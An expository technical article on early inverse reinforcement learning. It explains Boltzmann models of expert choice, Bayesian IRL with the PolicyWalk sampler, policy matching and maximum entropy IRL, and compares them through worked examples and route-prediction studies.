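# Early inverse reinforcement learning with Boltzmann expert models: Bayesian, natural gradient and maximum likelihood methods

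## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward, a number that scores each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and computes behaviour that collects as much of it as possible, whereas IRL infers the reward from the behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem's older name, inverse optimal control, to Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and its present name to Stuart Russell in 1998. Between 2007 and 2011, three research groups worked on the problem by assuming that the observed agent, or expert, usually but not always picks the better action.

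One practical reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, and a designer would have to put an exact weight on each. Both researchers could drive, but neither believed they could specify a reward for driving well. Engineers they spoke to adjusted rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right. Demonstrating good driving is much easier, provided that a machine can learn something useful from the demonstration.

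### Markov decision processes and planning

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a discount factor γ and a reward r(s,a). P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less. Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone and write r(s). Ramachandran and Amir do so in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) because observed behaviour usually reveals little about the rewards for individual actions, and a reward function with too many parameters would overfit.

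A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state at once. Its action values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

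Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it chooses only among the actions with the highest Q*.

Consider an example world with two rooms, left and right, and two actions, stay and switch, that always succeed. At each step, the agent receives the reward of the room in which it chooses its action, which is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Staying on the right forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Switching from the left is therefore worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, while staying there one more step before switching is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Leaving the right room and coming straight back is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, compared with 2 for staying. The optimal policy is to switch on the left and stay on the right, and a single wrong choice in either room reduces the value by 0.5.

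Computing the action values or the optimal policy for a given reward is called planning. For a fixed policy and a state-only reward, the Bellman equations are linear, with the solution V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹r, where P^π is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under π. Solving them directly takes on the order of |S|³ operations. The maximum in the optimality equation makes it nonlinear, so planners usually iterate. Value iteration substitutes a guess at Q* into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, then repeats with the result. Each sweep takes about |S|²|A| multiplications and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat policy iteration and linear programming as alternatives.

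On a 16-by-16 grid with four actions, one full sweep takes about 262,000 multiplications. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error a thousandfold takes nearly 700 sweeps, or about 180 million multiplications. Most grids need far fewer, since each action leads to only a few cells. A computer can do this quickly once, but an IRL method has to plan again for each reward it considers. Ramachandran and Amir call finding Q* for a single candidate "an expensive operation".

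### The inverse problem and its two goals

In IRL, the learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward. It also has demonstrations, which are recorded state-action pairs (s₁,a₁), (s₂,a₂), … from an agent called the expert. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains those demonstrations, or the expert's whole policy if the learner has it. Knowing the transition probabilities is a substantial assumption. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012, first appeared in 2007) points out that the learner could also estimate them from samples, which need not come from the expert.

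A reward with a separate number for each state soon has too many unknowns. The usual remedy is a linear reward,

r_θ(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θₖφₖ(s,a),

in which the features φ are known measurements and the reward weights θ are what the learner has to find. In the driving case one feature might be 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, and another might mark the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with one feature for each 16-by-16 block, which brought 16,384 unknowns down to 64. A table of state rewards is the special case with one feature per state. The price of features is that somebody has to choose them, and a linear reward cannot express a preference that the features miss.

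Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, distinguish IRL in the strict sense, which looks for a stand-in for the expert's reward, from apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy that performs well under the expert's reward, whatever that reward is. Recovering the reward matters when the reward itself is of interest, as in models of animal learning. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of a poker program that exploits an opponent's fondness for certain hands.

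In apprenticeship learning, Neu and Szepesvári defend inferring a reward instead of simply copying the expert's actions by supervised learning. The expert avoids some states, so demonstrations there are sparse and a copied policy is unreliable. With a reward and the known dynamics, the learner can compute an action for every state. The reward is also useful if the environment changes. Arora and Doshi note that even a small change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still holds and the learner only has to plan again.

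Success at one goal does not guarantee success at the other. In the two-room world, a reward can be written as a pair of numbers, with the left room's reward first. The rewards (0, 1) and (0, 100) are numerically far apart but have the same optimal policy, while (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) are almost identical but have opposite optimal policies.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a complete and error-free record of the expert's policy does not determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action value is zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. If r is a solution, so is λr for any positive number λ, because multiplying both sides of the Bellman optimality equation by λ turns Q* into λQ* and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ranking, since it adds c/(1 − γ) to every action value.

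Fixing the scale and banning the zero reward would not make the solution unique, since Neu and Szepesvári note that non-trivial problems have many solutions besides the rescaled ones. Ramachandran and Amir draw a four-state example in which the expert keeps returning to one state, from which its action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value the state it returns to, or it may value either of the other two and go back only because that is the way to reach them. The policy alone does not determine which. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise describe the reward as unidentifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

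The ambiguity is harmless if the apprentice stays in the expert's environment and the reward it settles on does not leave bad actions tied with good ones. It matters when the environment changes, and handling such changes was a main reason for learning a reward. Suppose the two-room world adds a penalty of 2 for switching rooms. Under the reward (0, 1), moving from left to right yields −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, so the agent should stay. Under (0, 10), the move yields −2 + 0.5 × 20 = 8, so it should go. Both rewards fit the original demonstrations equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, still treat this as the central difficulty. They call the rewards that fit the demonstrations a "feasible set". Rewards in this set can lead to different policies in a new setting, so the learner needs some further criterion to choose among them.

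### Two early ways of choosing

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by describing the whole set of solutions. Let P^π hold the transition probabilities under the expert's policy and Pₐ those for taking some other action a. In the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives, the expert's policy is optimal for a state reward r if and only if, for every alternative a,

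(P^π − Pₐ)(I − γP^π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every state. The term (I − γP^π)⁻¹r is the value of the expert's policy, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better next state. In the two-room world it reduces to one inequality: the right room pays at least as much as the left.

The zero reward also satisfies this condition, so Ng and Russell chose, among the rewards that satisfy it, the one that most sharply separates the expert's action from the next best. They limited the size of the rewards and penalised the sum of their absolute values. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The problem can be solved as a linear program. They also gave a version for a learner that has only sampled trajectories of the expert.

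The weakness is that the inferred reward depends heavily on the preference. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1 and a small penalty, the two-room program returns −1 for the left room and 1 for the right, whatever the expert's actual reward was. With a large enough penalty it returns zero for both, and the demonstrations provide no evidence about which penalty is right.

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance rather than recover its reward. They assumed that the reward was linear, with weights θ, in state features between 0 and 1. They defined a policy's feature expectations μ(π) as the expected discounted sum of each feature when following the policy, so the policy's value is θ·μ(π). If the apprentice's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less. Abbeel and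 Ng assumed that the true weight vector was one of these, so the apprentice does not need to identify it.

Their algorithm builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. If that margin is ε or less, it stops. Otherwise it plans for those weights, adds the resulting optimal policy to the collection and searches again. At the end, a person can pick a policy from the collection, or the apprentice can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

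Abbeel and Ng proved that, for k features, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to k/((1−γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories suffice for success with probability 1 − δ. The second bound is loose. For 64 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about ten million trajectories. Neu and Szepesvári object that the method relies on exact knowledge of the features, including their correct scales.

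### An expert that makes a mistake

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the expert always acts optimally. Suppose the expert in the two-room world starts on the left, switches, stays on the right for eight steps and then switches back, making ten decisions in all. The eight stays are optimal only if the reward in the right room is at least as high as in the left, and the last switch is optimal only if the reverse is true. Both conditions hold only if the rewards are equal, a degenerate case in which every policy is optimal. One mistake in ten decisions therefore rules out every informative reward. More generally, if the expert has taken two different actions in the same state, the optimality condition forces an exact tie between them. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

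Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds when the expert makes such slips, because it does not require an optimal expert. But the slips affect the feature expectations that the apprentice has to match, and the apprentice is guaranteed only a performance close to what the expert achieved with those slips.

In a probabilistic model of the expert, better actions are more likely but not certain, so a mistake makes a reward less plausible without excluding it. Such a model can also make the zero reward less plausible than other rewards. Under the zero reward, the expert is indifferent between the two actions and would produce the ten decisions above with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. An expert that picks the better action nine times in ten would produce them with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, some forty times as high. The three methods of 2007 to 2011 all model the expert with a Boltzmann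 policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)) and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions.

The three methods use the Boltzmann model of the expert in different ways. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined it with a prior over rewards and drew samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. In the same year Neu and Szepesvári adjusted the reward weights to minimise the squared error between the resulting Boltzmann policy and the expert's observed action frequencies. In 2011 Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

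## Modelling the expert's action choices with a Boltzmann distribution

An expert that follows a Boltzmann policy chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available in s. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the action with the highest value. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels the sum and leaves

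ln [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)).

The odds between two actions therefore depend only on the difference in their values. In the two-room world, the better action's value is 0.5 higher, so an expert with β = 1 picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. The expert needs β = ln 9 / 0.5, or about 4.4, to pick it nine times in ten.

IRL uses this equation in reverse, to infer action values from the expert's observed choices. The frequencies of a Boltzmann expert's actions give the differences between their values, in units of 1/β, whereas an optimal expert's behaviour shows only which action is best.

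### The likelihood of the demonstrations

For demonstrations (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ), the likelihood of the reward weights θ is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices:

L(θ) = Πₜ exp(βQ_θ(sₜ,aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_θ(sₜ,b)).

Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by assuming that the expert tries to maximise its total reward, without exploring to learn about its environment, and that its policy is stationary. A stationary policy gives each action the same probability every time the expert visits a state, regardless of what happened before, so the choices are independent given the states. An expert that is still learning violates stationarity, as does one that alternates between two good routes for variety. The state must also include everything the expert responds to. For example, if the state omits traffic, a driver's turn to avoid a jam looks like a mistake.

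The full probability of a recorded trajectory also includes the probability of each transition. If these transition probabilities are known, they multiply the likelihood of every reward by the same number, so the learner can ignore them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in econometrics, gives the likelihood both with and without these terms.

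The denominators, however, depend on θ, so they must stay in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior absorbs them into a single constant, which would be correct only if they were the same for every reward. Without them, the likelihood would grow with the values of the actions taken, so raising every reward would make any demonstrations look more probable.

### Where the formula comes from

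The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived this kind of choice rule in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as exp(βQ) gives the Boltzmann form.

Economists derived the same distribution differently, in a version called the multinomial logit model. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in 1973 and John Rust's extension to sequences of choices in 1987. In this model the agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a part of the reward that the agent can see and the observer cannot. If the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the observer sees each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ),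 where σ is the scale of the distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also identifies this with the Boltzmann model, so β is 1/σ. On this reading, a low β means that the observer is missing a lot of information, and the expert may be choosing perfectly well.

The Gumbel assumption is mostly a convenience. Normally distributed shocks are at least as natural, but they give no closed-form expression for the choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive.

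### A choice between two destinations

Suppose an expert stands at a fork. Going left ends the run with reward θ₁. Going right leads to a second state, where the only action collects θ₂ and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action values at the fork are θ₁ for left and 0.9θ₂ for right. In ten runs, the expert goes right eight times.

Let β = 1 and write d for the difference 0.9θ₂ − θ₁. The probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the log-likelihood is

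8 ln P(right) + 2 ln P(left).

Its derivative with respect to d is 8 − 10·P(right), which is zero when P(right) = 0.8. The likelihood therefore peaks where

0.9θ₂ − θ₁ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

At the peak the ten choices have probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, nearly seven times their probability under the zero reward.

The condition describes a line in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂, so there is still no single answer. The line includes (0, 1.54), where the right-hand destination is attractive, (−1.39, 0), where the left-hand one is unpleasant, and (20, 23.76), where both are very good. More runs at the same fork would locate the line more precisely but would not narrow it to a single point.

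The pairs give different predictions once the environment changes. If the road to the right becomes one step longer, its value falls to 0.81θ₂. An expert with rewards (−1.39, 0) still goes right 80% of the time, but the figure falls to 78% for rewards (0, 1.54) and to 32% for (20, 23.76).

Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. For any function h of the state, adding γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)h(s′) − h(s) to the reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the change takes away on leaving a state what it added on entering. At the fork, setting h to 1.39 at the start, 1.54 in the second state and 0 at the end turns (0, 1.54) into (−1.39, 0). One remedy is to fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. For example, setting θ₁ = 0 leaves θ₂ = 1.54 as the only solution. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong value still fits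 the observed behaviour perfectly and the error appears only in a new environment.

Ten choices also leave d itself uncertain. At d = 3, where the expert would go right 95% of the time, the demonstrations are still 23% as probable as at the peak. If the expert had gone right all ten times, the likelihood would have no peak and would keep rising towards 1 as d increased.

### The inverse temperature and the scale of the reward

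The value of β in the example was arbitrary. Rescaling the rewards rescales the action values by the same factor, and the Boltzmann formula contains only the product βQ. Doubling the rewards and halving β therefore leaves the probability of every possible set of demonstrations unchanged. At the fork, the data determine only that

β(0.9θ₂ − θ₁) ≈ 1.386.

The difference in value could be 0.69 with β = 2 or 13.9 with β = 0.1. No amount of data from the fork will distinguish an expert with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully, because both produce the same record.

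The scale has to be fixed by convention, usually by setting β and reading the rewards in units of 1/β. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used β = 0.5. The alternative is to fix the size of the rewards and estimate β. In a Bayesian method, a prior that favours rewards of a certain size also sets the scale, but the information about scale then comes from the prior, not from the expert. Comparing the sizes of the rewards inferred for two experts makes sense only if there is reason to think they have the same β.

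### Three uses of the same formula

What β means, and so how to choose it, differs among the methods of 2007 to 2011.

Ramachandran and Amir use β to represent the observer's "degree of confidence" in the expert's ability to choose well. The observer sets β before seeing the data, and it determines how strongly each action counts as evidence. If left is better than right by 1 under some reward, a single move to the right has probability 0.27 under that reward when β = 1, but only 0.007 when β = 5. A confident observer would therefore nearly rule out the reward after one such move. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge that β is uncertain, but treat it as fixed for simplicity.

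Policy matching uses the Boltzmann formula for smoothing. Neu and Szepesvári start from an expert that acts optimally for some reward, and they want to adjust θ by following a gradient. An optimal policy gives them no useful gradient, because at the fork it jumps from always left to always right as d passes zero and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in θ usually has no effect. The Boltzmann policy changes gradually instead. Neu and Szepesvári (2008) explain in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they use it because it makes the policy a differentiable function of the action values. Here β is a setting of the numerical procedure, and a high value keeps the policy close to optimal but brings back the flat regions.

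Neu and Szepesvári (2007) say that a strictly random policy has the further benefit of forcing a unique solution when the expert's policy is deterministic. The fork is a counterexample, because if the expert always goes right, the fit keeps improving as d grows and no finite pair of rewards is best.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the formula as a generative model of the demonstrations, in which the expert chooses each action at random with the probabilities the formula gives. β is then a property of the expert, and a wrong value misdescribes how the expert acts. But they do not insist on this literal reading. They also value the formula because it makes the likelihood smooth, note that other mappings from values to probabilities could be used, and in their main grid test took the demonstrations from an optimal policy.

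At the fork, all three methods lead to the same line. The likelihood is highest on that line, as is the posterior if the prior is flat, and the squared error of policy matching is zero there. In larger problems the methods can give different results, partly because they do not all calculate the value of the next state in the same way.

### What the next state is worth

The second state at the fork has only one action, so its value is the value of that action. When a state has several actions, planning must reduce their values to one number to pass back to the preceding state, a step called a backup. The 2007 methods pass back the maximum, as in the Bellman optimality equation. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues pass back the Boltzmann average, Σ_b P(b|s′)Q(s′,b), but leave open whether value iteration with this average converges over an infinite horizon. Maximum entropy methods, which began in 2008,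 pass back the log-sum-exp, (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(βQ(s′,b)).

For a next state whose two actions are worth 1 and 0, the results are:

| Value passed back | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann average | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Log-sum-exp | 1.948 | 1.313 | 1.001 |

The maximum is the right value for an expert that will make no more mistakes. Combined with a Boltzmann policy, it describes a slightly inconsistent expert, which errs at every step but always plans as if it will choose perfectly from then on. The Boltzmann average is the reward an expert can expect if it keeps choosing as noisily as before.

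The log-sum-exp is higher than either because it equals the average plus a bonus for randomness. At β = 1 the bonus is the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Here the sum is 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. Economists interpret the bonus as the agent's average gain from seeing the ε terms before it chooses in the next state and taking them into account. IRL researchers often treat it as a direct preference for acting randomly, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would have that preference.

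The bonus also grows with the number of actions. If both actions in the next state have value 1, their maximum and average are 1, but the log-sum-exp is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.693.

These differences change the predicted behaviour. Suppose going right at the fork now leads to the state with values 1 and 0, while going left gives a reward of 0.9 at once. With β = 1, the expert goes right 50% of the time under the maximum, 44% under the Boltzmann average and 57% under the log-sum-exp. A reward fitted with one backup will therefore misrepresent the expert if it is later used to plan with another. The differences shrink as β rises. Switching backups does not help separate β from the scale of the reward, because all three values double when the action values double and β halves.

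### Noise per action and noise per trajectory

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attached the randomness to whole trajectories instead of single actions. They began with Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature counts. Many different distributions over trajectories match the same counts, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which shows no preference among trajectories beyond what the counts require. In a deterministic environment this gives

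P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a trajectory, f_ζ is the sum of the features along it and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, whatever the choices along the way. In a deterministic environment, fitting θ is also a convex problem, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. With noise per action it can.

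In a deterministic environment without discounting, a Boltzmann policy with the log-sum-exp backup produces noise per trajectory, even though the expert chooses one action at a time. Suppose V(s) is the log-sum-exp value of state s at β = 1, and the expert chooses each action with probability exp(r + V(s′) − V(s)). If the final state has value zero, multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels every V except the one at the start. The product is exp(total reward)/exp(V(start)), which is the maximum entropy distribution. The 2007 models differ from this policy only in backing up the maximum instead of the log-sum-exp, which changes the action probabilities when one action leads to more later choices than another.

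### The label-bias objection

Suppose two roads lead out of A. One runs straight to B, and the other goes to a junction C, from which two more roads lead to B. Each of the three routes has a total reward of −3.

With noise per action and the maximum backup, both roads out of A have value −3, so the expert takes each half the time. It again chooses evenly at C, so it takes the direct route on 50% of trips and each route through C on 25%. With noise per trajectory, it takes each route a third of the time. On the return journey, all three roads start at B and the action-level model also gives each route a third, so its prediction for the same three routes depends on the direction of travel.

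Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences of words. The action-level model compares routes only with the alternatives at each junction, so it gives too little probability to routes through heavily branching areas. The best route may not even be the most likely. If one of the routes through C improves to −2.8, the action-level model with β = 1 gives it 30% and the direct route 45%, although the direct route is worse. The trajectory model gives them 38% and 31%.

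The bias can carry over to the inferred reward. If drivers use the three routes equally often, two thirds of them take the road towards C. Fitting an action-level model to these choices then makes this road appear better by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though it is no better.

But the objection assumes that drivers choose among complete routes. Suppose the two roads from C are the two sides of the same small square. Few drivers would regard them as separate options, so 50% for the direct route seems about right. A trajectory model instead gives the road through C two thirds of the traffic, because it splits near the end. With ten such squares in a row, there would be 1,024 routes on that side, and the direct road would get less than 0.1% of the traffic. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem: painting half the buses another colour should not reduce the number of people who drive.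 The problem arises here because trajectory models apply Luce's axiom to whole routes.

### Taxi routes and later tests

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks and matched them to a road network with over 300,000 segments. They dropped about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too roundabout, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Each model had to predict a trip's route given its origin and destination.

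| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant but not large. The action-level model achieved about three quarters of maximum entropy's improvement over predicting the fastest route. Some of its 1.49 percentage point shortfall came from predicting routes from its biased probabilities, because using the same learned costs to find the lowest-cost route recovered 0.44 points. The gap in log probability means that maximum entropy made the average route nearly three times as probable, but Ziebart and colleagues fitted that model over a limited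 class of reasonably good routes, and spreading the probability over fewer routes raises the share of each.

Later comparisons do not show a consistent winner. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tested both kinds of model on trips in nine metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. With a linear reward, the action-level model predicted 45.24% of car trips correctly and the maximum entropy model 45.21%. Across four types of reward, for cars and for two-wheelers, the action-level model was ahead in five of the eight comparisons. It also had the largest lead, 46.17% against 45.44% for cars with a neural-network reward. Each prediction was the highest-reward route under the learned reward, so label bias could reduce accuracy only by affecting that reward.

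Outside route choice, the evidence is similarly mixed. Neu and Szepesvári treated the construction of a sentence's parse tree as a series of choices by an expert. On a single test set, policy matching reduced errors by 26.46% and maximum entropy by 20.73%, but cross-validation showed no significant difference between the two. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' grid test, where trajectories had at most 60 steps, maximum entropy performed worse than the other methods. They suggest that maximum entropy is best suited to very long demonstrations.

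### When noise per action is the better description

Noise per trajectory suits an expert who compares complete plans before starting, as an experienced taxi driver might. Noise per action is a better fit for an expert who decides at each step, sometimes misses a turn and then makes the best of the new position. It is also safer if many available trajectories differ only trivially, as with the small squares.

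Random transitions are another reason to prefer the action-level model. Ziebart and colleagues could extend their formula to random transitions only by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, so an action-level expert takes each half the time. In the approximate trajectory model, the safe action has weight e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble has weight (e² + e⁰)/2 = 4.19, so the expert gambles 61% of the time. A learner using this model could mistake indifference to risk for a dislike of the risky outcome. Rawat and Rust's version of the log-sum-exp backup avoids this problem by averaging over the next states before taking the exponential, which makes the two actions equally likely.

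Trajectory models can also fail when the expert could travel in loops. If every junction offers two onward roads and each road has a reward of −c, every extra step doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by e^(−c). The sum of these weights, Z(θ), is finite only if c > ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The Google Maps researchers had this problem during training, when the loss jumped as rewards came close to zero. The action-level model avoided it because it needs only the best route from each junction.

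*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* also tests a compromise, which counts all routes for the first H steps and assumes the best route from there on. It is the same as the action-level model when H = 1 and as maximum entropy when H is unlimited. The most accurate setting was H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The suggested explanation is that people consider all the routes within some horizon and use an approximation beyond it.

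## Sampling a posterior over rewards with Bayesian IRL

At the fork, the likelihood alone left a whole line of equally good rewards. Bayesian IRL keeps all of them and weights each by how plausible it was to begin with. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the observer believes about the rewards before seeing the expert act. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior:

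P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) L(θ),

where L(θ) is the Boltzmann likelihood, calculated from the optimal action values Q*. In their version θ has one entry for each of the N states. The observer chooses a prior and a value of β, draws samples from the posterior by a random walk, averages the samples and plans for the average reward.

### Choosing a prior

Most of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir consider treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from the same distribution. An observer who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior from −R_max to R_max. Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a flat prior with no limits, but it does not give a usable posterior. The likelihood at the fork depends only on 0.9θ₂ − θ₁, so it is constant along infinitely long lines, and the posterior has infinite total weight and no mean. The same happens in any MDP that runs forever,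 because adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. A sampler would still produce samples, but their average would drift without settling.

If most states probably have rewards close to zero, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero is more suitable. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). It has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it suits problems in which a few states matter a great deal. When the two priors have the same standard deviation, the ratio of the density four standard deviations from zero to the density at zero is about ten times as large for the Laplace as for the Gaussian.

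The logarithm of the Laplace prior is the absolute-value penalty in Ng and Russell's linear program. Ramachandran and Amir state that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the program is equivalent to finding the MAP estimate, the single most probable reward, under this prior. The penalties match, but the terms that reward fit to the expert's behavior match only roughly. Ng and Russell's term grows in proportion to the expert's margin over the next best action, while the Boltzmann log-likelihood levels off once the margin is large compared with 1/β.

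For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. Its density is proportional to 1/√(x(1−x)), where x = r/R_max. Under this symmetric prior, on average half of all states have rewards in the upper half of the range, and a fifth have rewards above 90% of the maximum. A maze with one goal among a hundred cells requires a Beta distribution skewed toward low rewards.

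The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops the assumption of independence:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−J Σ θₛθₛ′ − H Σ θₛ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. With this sign convention, a negative J makes neighbours likely to have similar rewards, and H shifts the general level. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which a state records the player's position and facts such as whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one such fact are neighbours, and their rewards are usually similar. Once the player is picking up the treasure, for example, it hardly matters whether the door is locked.

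### PolicyWalk step by step

With ten possible rewards in each of 16 states there are 10¹⁶ candidates, too many to evaluate one by one. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, instead wanders over a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ and spends time at each point in proportion to its posterior probability. It adapts the grid walk, one of three random walks that Vempala (2005) describes in *Geometric Random Walks*. PolicyWalk works as follows:

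1. Pick a random grid point θ and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's action values and switching to any better actions.
2. Pick one of the 2N neighbours of θ at random. A neighbour θ̃ differs from θ by δ in the reward of one state.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy π under θ̃.
4. If some action now beats the one π chooses, run policy iteration from π to get a new optimal policy π̃. Otherwise keep π.
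5. Move to θ̃, with its policy, with probability min{1, P(θ̃)/P(θ)}, where P is the posterior. Otherwise stay at θ with the old policy. Then return to step 2.

The acceptance rule in step 5 makes the walk spend time at each point in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose θ̃ is four times as probable as θ. The walk accepts every proposed move from θ to θ̃ but only a quarter of those in the other direction. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends four times as long at θ̃ as at θ. Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, note the same balance for a grid walk with this rule. Because the rule uses only a ratio of posterior probabilities, the constant that makes them sum to 1 doesn't have to be computed.

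The balance also requires the walk to propose each move as often as its reverse. A program that chooses only among neighbours inside the region breaks this rule at the edge of the grid and visits the middle too often. Vempala's grid walk avoids this by also proposing points outside the region and staying put when it draws one.

Steps 3 and 4 avoid most of the planning. For a fixed policy, V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹θ is linear in the rewards, so changing one reward by δ changes each state's value by δ times one entry of the inverse matrix. A sampler that stores the matrix therefore needs little computation to update the values and check whether π is still optimal. When π has to change, the new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a few steps of policy iteration are typically enough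 to find it.

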